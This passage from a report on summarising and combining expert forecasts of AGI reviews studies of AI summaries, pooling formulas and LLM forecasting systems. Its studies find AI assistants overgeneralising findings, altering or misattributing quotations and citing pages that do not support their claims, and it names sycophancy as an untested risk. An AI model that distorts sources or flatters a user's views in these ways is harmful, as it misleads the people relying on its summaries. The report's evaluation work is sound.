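Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained one much more often:

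| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The warning made broad conclusions more likely for every model here except Claude, though it was meant to help. Across the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%.

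Medical experts' summaries of the full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that humans might do less well if the comparison used summaries from a university press office.

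The paper also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts with the plain request, that is true on average only because of LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The paper recommends Claude because the summaries from its versions didn't differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41%, even though only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the originals was significant.

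The standard is also strict. A summary counted as too broad if it reported that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the abstract had used "did not". Few readers would call that a mistake, but tense matters in a summary of forecasts. Changing "researchers in 2023 gave an even chance by 2047" to "experts expect it by 2047" drops the survey date and the probability, and makes the respondents sound like experts in general. Dropping the quantity was the most common change in the study. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that audiences can differ in how they read such unquantified statements.

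### AI assistants' answers about the news

News is closer to AI forecasting than medicine is, because the facts keep changing and people disagree about what they mean. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a large test of how AI assistants answer news questions, run in 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

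They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, including claims that the cited page didn't support, were the most common at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, far more than the others.

Errors in direct quotations are the most worrying for anyone summarising experts. Of 1,053 answers with a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity changed only the tone when it quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", where she had said "savage pay cuts". But another of its answers changed the claim. It included an unattributed quotation saying that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet", when the source had quoted the European Parliament as saying that they "are not up for negotiation". Searching the sources for the exact quotations would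 have caught both errors.

The assistants also mixed articles from different dates into one account, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle singled out as a serious problem with developing stories. A model given several waves of LEAP could make the same mistake and report a change in the panel's views over time as disagreement among its members.

These rates don't apply directly to summaries of forecasts. The assistants had to find their own sources, so the 45% includes errors from both searching and summarising, whereas a model that receives the rationales from its user only has to summarise them. The study also didn't compare the assistants with human writers, and the broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work.

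The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its answers from the two rounds give a rough idea of the trend:

| Share of BBC answers with a significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

Accuracy improved least. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, didn't improve on it at all.

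### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either study with the models of late 2026, and the models the studies tested are now well out of date. Newer evidence is more limited, but it suggests that factual errors have become rare while overstatement has not.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write research papers and check one another's work. People audited five finished papers by hand, some from the group and some from a single agent. The numbers were almost always right. In one of the group's papers, the auditors checked 189 numbers and found no errors, but one of its 38 claims was wrong. The remaining mistakes were mostly claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although the group produced about ninety times as much text. Five papers are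 too few to show which system is better, but the results suggest that extra rounds of checking by models may not remove overly broad claims.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, similarly reports that in the news business, chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

Sometimes the source itself overstates its results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers take a result about particular models and state it about "AI" or language models as a whole. A faithful summary of such an abstract repeats the exaggeration. Writing that "language models exaggerate" would make the same mistake with Peters and Chin-Yee's results, because rates of exaggeration on the same medical abstracts ranged from 19% to 93% across models.

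### Hedges, minority views and the asker's opinion

These studies barely measured some of the ways a summary of expert opinion can fail. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad claims were, and noticed that many of the broadened ones still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep a hedge and still overgeneralise. The EBU's journalists complained that the assistants sounded overconfident, and reported that the assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, but the journalists didn't count how often an answer dropped a doubt that its source had expressed.

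The closest measure of how often minority views are lost is the EBU's finding that 14% of answers lacked enough context. That figure combines missing background with missing perspectives, because the journalists rated them together. Answers were poor on questions that depend on opinion. A significant problem other than sourcing appeared in 40% of the answers on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, compared with 9% of those on how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup.

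Models also tend to agree with whatever opinion their user expresses, which is called sycophancy. Neither study tested for it, because neither varied what the user seemed to believe. A direct experiment would have a model summarise the same rationales twice, once for a user who says AGI is close and once for a user who says it's decades away, and compare the summaries. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI forecasts, and no measurement of how often summaries of them leave out hedges or minority views. This is a serious gap, since people who ask about AGI often have a strong view already.

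### How language models drafted RAND's review

The best-documented use of language models to summarise opinion on AGI is the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. They wrote it between October and December 2025 and updated it during peer review in early 2026. The lead researcher supplied outlines and the main ideas, which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro turned into drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 was also used later. The team then checked the drafts, added recent publications and sent problems back to the models, repeating this process dozens of times. People decided what was relevant and what to recommend, but the models wrote most of the final prose.

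Besides the citation errors and outdated facts, reviewers kept finding repeated points, terms that changed meaning between sections, and unsupported claims. The team also watched for blind spots that all the models might share. It believes this method let a small group produce a more comprehensive and rigorous review in less time, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a review that people wrote alone.

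The review's main finding is that surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. It also finds that these methods are immature. Different definitions explain much of the disagreement among experts, though people with similar training looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The review therefore advises governments to prepare for several possible futures rather than plan around a single date.

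To explain the disagreement, the review sorts experts into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, mostly from more computing power. "Paradigm shift advocates" think the field needs new ideas first, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect the economy to take until the 2040s or longer to change. According to the review, the camps disagree about whether scaling is enough, how fast the economy will adopt AI, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. For each question, the review describes what evidence would help settle it.

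The review's free prose explains why an economist and an engineer can look at the same systems and give dates decades apart, which a table of counts could not do. But it doesn't give the number of experts in each camp, so economic skeptics could be a small minority or most of the profession. The review presents the camps as ideal types, and many people hold a mixture of these views.

In their 2023 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. That difference doesn't match any of the three camps, and a summary organised around arguments would probably miss it.

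### Tracing the review's claims

The claims below were chosen because they are easy to compare with their sources, so they don't give an error rate for the review. A model and a person both worked on the text, so it isn't possible to tell which of them introduced each error. The headline dates that RAND reports from the researcher survey are all correct, but the wording around them contains errors.

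The review's third chapter misstates the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as the review's second chapter correctly states. The newer survey asked about machines that do *every* task *better and more cheaply* than human workers, which is a much higher bar, and the review's summary describes this definition correctly. The 69-year gap between this milestone and full automation of labour is puzzling under the correct definition, but the wrong one makes it look natural, because automating most professions is plainly easier than automating all of them.

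The review presents this gap as an effect of how the survey framed its questions, but Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what caused it. Framing may explain it, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs. Some respondents may also have misread full automation as requiring employers to adopt the machines, as RAND's summary does, although they were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

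The review says framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, but this figure also looks too small. In the researcher survey, people who gave a year for each probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. People who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away, a difference of 17 years.

The review also cites LEAP to show how much experts disagree about AI in mathematics. It says that a quarter of them gave an 81% likelihood of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. In the report by Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave *more than* 81% and another quarter *less than* 30%. The review presents these cutoffs as the groups' forecasts, which makes the experts look closer together than they were. It also omits that the LEAP question counted an AI that "substantially assists" in a solution as well as one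 that finds it alone.

The two figures that the review offers as a sign of uncertainty in the forecasts measure only how much the experts disagree. On questions that let experts express their own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, so a summary that reports only the disagreement leaves out about half of the variation.

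## Formulas for combining forecasts

Someone who has read the experts' forecasts and their reasons may still need a single number to plan with. Suppose five people put the chance of some event by 2030 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The usual aggregation rules treat all five equally, yet their results range from 16% to 31%.

### Five rules applied to the same forecasts

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
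| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 31% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p) | 25% |
| Extremised, with power 1.5 | the combined odds above, raised to the power 1.5 | 16% |
| Weighted mean | (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | depends on the weights |

The third and fourth rules use odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The five forecasts have odds of 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. Multiplying them gives 0.0039, and the fifth root of that is 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so the combined forecast is 0.33 / 1.33, or about 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is why many papers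 call the rule the log-odds mean.

Extremising pushes the combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A forecast of 25% has odds of 0.33, and raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. A power of 1 would leave the forecast at 25%.

Weights usually come from past accuracy. If the person who said 10% has the best record and gets three times the weight of each of the others, the weighted mean is 25%. If the person who said 80% has the best record instead, the weighted mean is 45%.

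The rules also differ in their sensitivity to extreme forecasts. If the lowest forecaster says 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean drops only from 31% to 30% and the median stays at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 25% to 13%. If that person says 0%, the geometric mean of odds falls to zero, whatever the other four say.

For a question with several possible outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the forecasts for each outcome and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* has an example in which one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric rule gives 75%, 15% and 10%, while the plain mean would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

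### When each rule is more accurate

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores. If the event doesn't happen, the five forecasters above average 0.171 and their mean forecast scores 0.096. If it does happen, they average 0.551 and the mean scores 0.476. The gain is 0.074 either way, which is the variance of the five forecasts. The mean won't necessarily beat the best forecaster or another rule for combining forecasts.

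Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each pooling rule is correct and test their answers in two-source simulations. The mean is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and you think each is equally likely to be the one who understands the subject. The probability is then half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of forecasts to argue for the mean.

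The geometric mean is more attractive when the low forecast reflects real knowledge. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski starts with forecasts of 10% and 1%, then changes the 1% to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one expert's probability is now ten times lower. The geometric mean drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. He adds that this sensitivity is an advantage only if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value, and they may just be overconfident.

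Extremising makes sense when forecasters know different things. If five people have each found a different reason to doubt something, together they have more reason to doubt it than any one of them does, and an average doesn't reflect this. Tammet and colleagues show that when the forecasters' evidence is fully independent and they all started from even odds, the right rule is to multiply the odds without taking a root. For the five forecasts above, the odds multiply to 0.0039, which gives a probability of 0.4%.

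The result depends heavily on the forecasters' starting point. If all five started from 20%, the formula has to avoid counting that 20% five times. Multiplying their odds and correcting for this gives 50%, because the person who moved from 20% to 80% must have seen much stronger evidence than anyone who moved down.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes a related point about rain. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremising should raise the 30%. The usual formula lowers it, because it moves forecasts away from 50%. In the worked example, which uses a power of 1.5, extremising away from 50% lowers a 25% forecast to 16%, while extremising away from a base rate of 20% raises it to 27%. AGI has no base rate, so even whether extremising should raise or lower a forecast is a matter of judgement.

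*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for an average closely related to the log-odds mean, moving the result slightly away from 50% (extremising) is more likely to help than to hurt when some forecasters know more than others. Most of the support for extremising comes from forecasting tournaments, where people could check it against hundreds of outcomes.

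### Tests of the rules on language models' forecasts

Recent comparisons use forecasts from language models because they are cheap to collect in bulk. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without search access for probabilities on 94 Manifold questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313, the median had 0.343, and the log-odds mean did worse than both. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241.

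All the simple rules scored worse than 0.25, which is what answering 50% to every question would have scored. This is probably because the models were overconfident, and in that situation the rule that stays closest to 50% tends to score best. That may be why the mean beat the other simple rules and learned weights beat everything. One of the best formulas in the study, which scored 0.243, used only two of the models and can only give answers between 27% and 73%. I would not choose a rule for well-informed human experts on this evidence.

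Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had far more data. They took forecasts from ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting on real events, and formed 1,121 pairs of models. For each pair they learned weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half:

| Rule | Pairs in which the combination matched or beat both members |
|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 96% |
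| Learned weights on log-odds | 91% |
| Plain mean | 66% |
| Log-odds mean | 61% |

The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct a pair that was generally too high or too low. The questions were split into halves at random, so the weights were tested on questions from the same period they were fitted to. Questions about the future would be harder. Still, the gap between learned and equal weights is much larger than the gap between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds.

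Learning weights requires a long record of resolved questions. Each of Peng and colleagues' comparisons had over 1,000 shared questions, and far fewer questions about AI progress have resolved. Weights learned from geopolitical questions could make the combined forecast less accurate, since superforecasters badly underestimated recent AI progress.

A source's weight should depend on more than its accuracy. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* describes the standard way to combine estimates of a quantity, which is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the result. If the estimates are independent, a source whose typical error is twice another's still gets a quarter of the other's weight. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its forecasting system was less accurate than prediction markets on a set of market questions, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the markets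 alone.

### Combining dates and ranges

Forecasts of a date need an extra step. If one expert gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and another gives it a 30% chance by 2035, the two probabilities can't be averaged because they are for different years. Analysts therefore fit a curve to each person's answers, as they did for the researcher survey, and combine the curves. Most often they take the mean of the probabilities at every year, which produces what statisticians call a mixture.

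Here are two invented experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Expert B | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 45% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

If we draw straight lines between the points, the combined curve reaches 50% in about 2046. A's curve reaches it in 2030 and B's in about 2087, so averaging their dates would give 2058, 12 years later than the combined curve.

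A single very distant date also distorts an average of dates. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Grace and colleagues fitted a type of curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the probabilities. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted probability was 99.98%. Adamczewski found very poor fits like this for more than 15% of the answers he examined, but the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly.

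The aggregation rule mattered much more. He compared the published approach with his own, which takes the median and puts the answers about tasks and occupations together:

| Question and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

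(The published 50% date for occupations is 2116, slightly later than in his table.)

The last row changes both the rule and the question, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. His separate charts show that the median gives later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, so the forecast looks more certain. This happens because most respondents give very low probabilities for full automation of labour by 2040 or 2060, while a minority give high ones. The minority pulls up the mean but not the median.

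For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so any single number in between is far from almost everyone's answer. Adamczewski therefore recommends showing the middle half of the answers next to the combined curve. In his combined version, the middle half ranges from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because for nearly every year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents had typed those numbers themselves. Setting a floor and a ceiling avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on the floor. If the lowest forecaster in the worked example said 0% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would be 19% with a floor of 1%, 13% with a floor of 0.1%, and 9% with a floor of 0.01%.

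### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

LEAP collects quantiles instead of dates, but the procedure is similar. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit. They then mix the curves, weighting the experts to match the intended survey population.

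The middle half of the mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. This range is wider than the typical expert's range of 9% to 28% because the mixture also includes disagreement between experts.

A standard formula separates the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10%, another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average variance of the two forecasts is 25. The variance of their means is 100, since each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%. Disagreement therefore accounts for 100 of the total variance of 125, or 80%.

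LEAP used this calculation to find that 49% of the variance for experts came from uncertainty within each expert and 51% from disagreement between them. For the public, only 37% came from uncertainty within each person. Disagreement makes up a larger share at longer horizons. On work hours, uncertainty within experts accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030.

These shares partly depend on the fitted curves. Variance is sensitive to extreme values, and LEAP collected no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the tails come from the curves. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

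They also warn that a mixture isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Even if every expert is well calibrated, the mixture generally isn't. Two experts with different information should know more together than either does alone, but mixing their curves tends to produce a wider range than a typical expert's. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, study rules that correct for this, including one that adjusts the spread. The mixture is a good summary of what experts believe, which is what LEAP uses it for, but it is probably too spread out to use as a forecast.

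### Sources that copy one another

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If LEAP's outdated 2% baseline for AI-assisted work hours led its panelists to forecast too low, adding another thousand panelists who saw the same 2% wouldn't have helped.

Write *r* for the correlation between any two sources' errors. If the errors are equally large, the average of *n* sources is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

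effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent forecasts.

| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so going from ten correlated sources to a hundred adds almost nothing. Adding one source whose errors differ from theirs can help a lot.

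*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated across answers to questions that asked for a rough estimate of a quantity. It used about 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers carried as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because each model had its own typical error on each question and mostly repeated it when asked again. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, which made thirty answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

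A low correlation between a model's answers isn't good in itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that answering more erratically also lowers the correlation, even if the model has learned nothing new.

The effective number is also the correct power for extremising in a simple case, where every forecaster starts from even odds and sees one signal. The signals are equally reliable, and their noise is normally distributed with correlation *r* between any two forecasters. For five forecasters with a correlation of 0.6, the power is about 1.5, as in the worked example. If they all saw the same signal, the power would be 1, so there would be no reason to extremise.

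Forecasts of AI timelines depend heavily on one another. Essays cite the researcher survey, reviews cite the essays and the prediction markets, and traders read all of them. Traders on Manifold's copy of the LEAP question could look up the experts' answer before betting. People on different panels may also ask the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult a single source that sounds authoritative.

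LEAP tried to avoid recruiting a circle of like-minded people by asking experts to suggest two other panelists they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Someone who collects timelines by searching the web has no such safeguard, and will find the people who write most.

Nobody can calculate *r* for AGI forecasts, because that requires knowing the forecasts' errors, and those questions haven't been resolved. Similar forecasts don't prove a high correlation, since people can agree because they are right. But a collector can still do better than assuming *r* is zero by removing duplicates and then averaging each group of sources that share authors or data, so that each group enters the final estimate once.

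Suppose a table has ten probabilities for the same event. Six are from writers who work closely together, and all six are 70%. The other four are 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%. The plain mean is 54%. Counting the six writers as one source gives 38%. They probably deserve somewhat more weight than one source and less than six, so reporting both figures would be reasonable.

### Forecasts of different events

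None of these rules can combine forecasts of different events, such as different definitions of AGI. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the researcher survey gives 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The average of these dates is 2037, but adding two more forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would move it to 2032, even though neither original forecast had changed.

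Adamczewski combines the answers to the survey's questions about tasks and occupations because he thinks they are two wordings of what should be the same question, and that readers will remember only one number anyway. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks. A combined figure makes it harder to cite one result and leave out the other.

His argument is strongest for questions that logically should have the same answer. But his date of 2073 depends on giving the two questions equal weight, and I would also show the two sets of answers separately because they differ so much. The argument doesn't extend to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher and of machines that can do every task, because one could arrive years before the other.

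Related forecasts can still serve as checks on each other. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do AI research better and more cheaply. So anyone who gives a higher probability to machines doing every task this well by some year than to machines doing AI research this well by then has made a mistake, which averaging the forecasts would hide.

### Using code for the arithmetic

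A language model that has collected ten forecasts can write "taken together, these suggest about 30%" without having calculated anything. The reader can't tell whether 30% is a mean, a median or a number that sounded right. (Letting a model weigh forecasts by judgement is a separate method, and needs its own test.) If the model writes and runs code instead, the rule and the inputs are open to inspection. This Python program does the worked example:

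```python
from statistics import mean, median
from math import prod

p = [0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80]
odds = prod(x / (1 - x) for x in p) ** (1 / len(p))

print(mean(p))                        # 0.31
print(median(p))                      # 0.20
print(odds / (1 + odds))              # 0.25
print(odds**1.5 / (1 + odds**1.5))    # 0.16
```

The comments show rounded results. Printing all four takes no extra effort and shows the reader how much the result depends on the rule. When a forecast changes, someone can edit one number and rerun the program.

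Human analysts need this discipline too. According to Adamczewski, earlier analyses of the researcher survey relied on notebooks whose parts had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. He replaced them with tested, open code, which AI Impacts planned to use for later surveys.

Code will still average the wrong numbers if it is given them, which can easily happen when values are missing. Some forecasting systems enter 50% when a run fails, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* calculates the effect. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the mean drops to 86% and the log-odds mean to 91%. The program should leave out the failed run and report that it did.

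## Language models as combiners and as panel members

A formula for combining forecasts can't take the forecasters' reasons into account. If one of five forecasters has misread the resolution criteria, the mean gives that forecast the same weight as the others. Someone who reads the rationales can spot the mistake and discount the forecast. Language models can read rationales too, so developers have tried using a model to study several forecasts and settle on a single forecast. Some have gone further and replaced the human panel with many runs of a model.

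### The AIA Forecaster, step by step

Bridgewater, an American investment firm, has published an unusually detailed account of a system that combines forecasts this way. The system starts with ten separate runs of one model, normally OpenAI's o3. In each run, the model searches the news, choosing each new query based on earlier results from that run, and then gives a probability with its reasoning.

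Another run, the supervisor, reads all ten answers and lists the points they disagree on, such as how often similar events have happened. It searches for evidence on those points, gives an updated forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the plain mean of the ten forecasts.

The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which here amounts to extremising with a power of about 1.73. It turns 30% into 19% and 70% into 81%. Bridgewater's team added it because models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, often something like 60% when 85% would be right.

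*AIA Forecaster* reports these Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Runs without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Plain mean of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor added, no correction | 0.1125 |
| Plain mean of ten runs, corrected | 0.1076 |
| Finished system | 0.1076 |

Good search made the largest difference. With the weaker of two search services and a fixed set of three queries per question, the score was 0.1217, barely better than with no search. Averaging runs also helped, and in a separate test on market questions, most of the gain from averaging came from the first five runs.

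The supervisor added little. Its score of 0.1125 is only slightly better than the plain mean's, and even this gain may disappear after the correction. In the last two rows of the table, the finished system, which includes the supervisor, has the same score as the corrected plain mean.

Simpler ways of using a model as the combiner scored worse than the plain mean. A model that read the ten forecasts and gave its own, without searching again, scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. The team read the models' reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

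*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes reusing Bridgewater's method in another system, where the final model was given the reasoning from each run but not the probabilities. The method did worse than the plain mean, though the test was preliminary and has no published figures. The same paper found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This correction suits models whose forecasts stay too close to 50%, but would make overconfident models worse.

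A supervisor is most useful when the forecasters disagree about something it can look up. For example, a supervisor could have caught the outdated baseline in LEAP's question about work hours, but it can't look up whether more computing power is enough for AGI.

### Against market prices, and combined with them

Bridgewater's team also tested the system on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system did worse than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts still added some information to the market price.

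The result was different on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the system scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097. Mixing the price back in made the system's score slightly worse. The system had already seen the price on these questions, so mixing it in again could add little.

A model given a good forecast may not use it well. Without search, a model that was given the price scored 0.103, worse than it would have scored by copying the price.

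Tests on past questions also carry a risk of leakage, because a search can return pages updated after the event. The team estimated that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information, and found that this barely affected the main scores. But leakage badly affected one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which seemed to beat every other model on the market questions until the team found leaks affecting 57% of those questions.

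Leakage can't explain results on markets that were still open when the forecasts were made. The team ran the system on open markets in August 2025, and 64 of them closed within days. On these, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to show that either was more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than answering 50% every time.

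### Models that see the human forecast

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a model can combine its own forecast with other people's. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The researchers then showed the models the human crowd's median forecast for each question and invited them to revise their own.

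GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The models made larger changes when they had started further from the crowd, and they narrowed their ranges when the crowd's forecast fell inside them, both of which look sensible. But simply averaging the machine and human forecasts gave a score of 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised answers.

The experiment used models from 2023, and its tests treated three runs on each question as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Its result still agrees with Bridgewater's finding that a model asked to combine several forecasts into one is often less accurate than their plain average. Anyone who uses a model to combine forecasts should therefore also calculate the plain average and report both.

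### Crowds of models

The other experiment in the same paper made the idea of a "silicon crowd" well known. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues put the 31 questions to 12 models, three times each, and took the median answer. They compared it with the median from the tournament, in which 925 people made at least one forecast. (Far fewer may have answered any one question, since the comparison used human forecasts from soon after each question opened.)

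The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the humans' had 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 31 questions the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. That is more than the 0.05 by which the models beat the score for always answering 50%. The result is compatible with the models being as good as the crowd or much worse.

The experiment also didn't show that a crowd of models beats its best member. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, but the difference from the crowd's score wasn't significant either. The models also leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, while 45% of the events happened.

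Later work has given less support to the idea that more models are better. A simple average of Douven's 15 models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and Metaculus found that 274 forecasting bots together were less accurate than the best ten.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models to combine when there is only enough money for five forecasts per question. They work at Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems. They considered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. They tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament.

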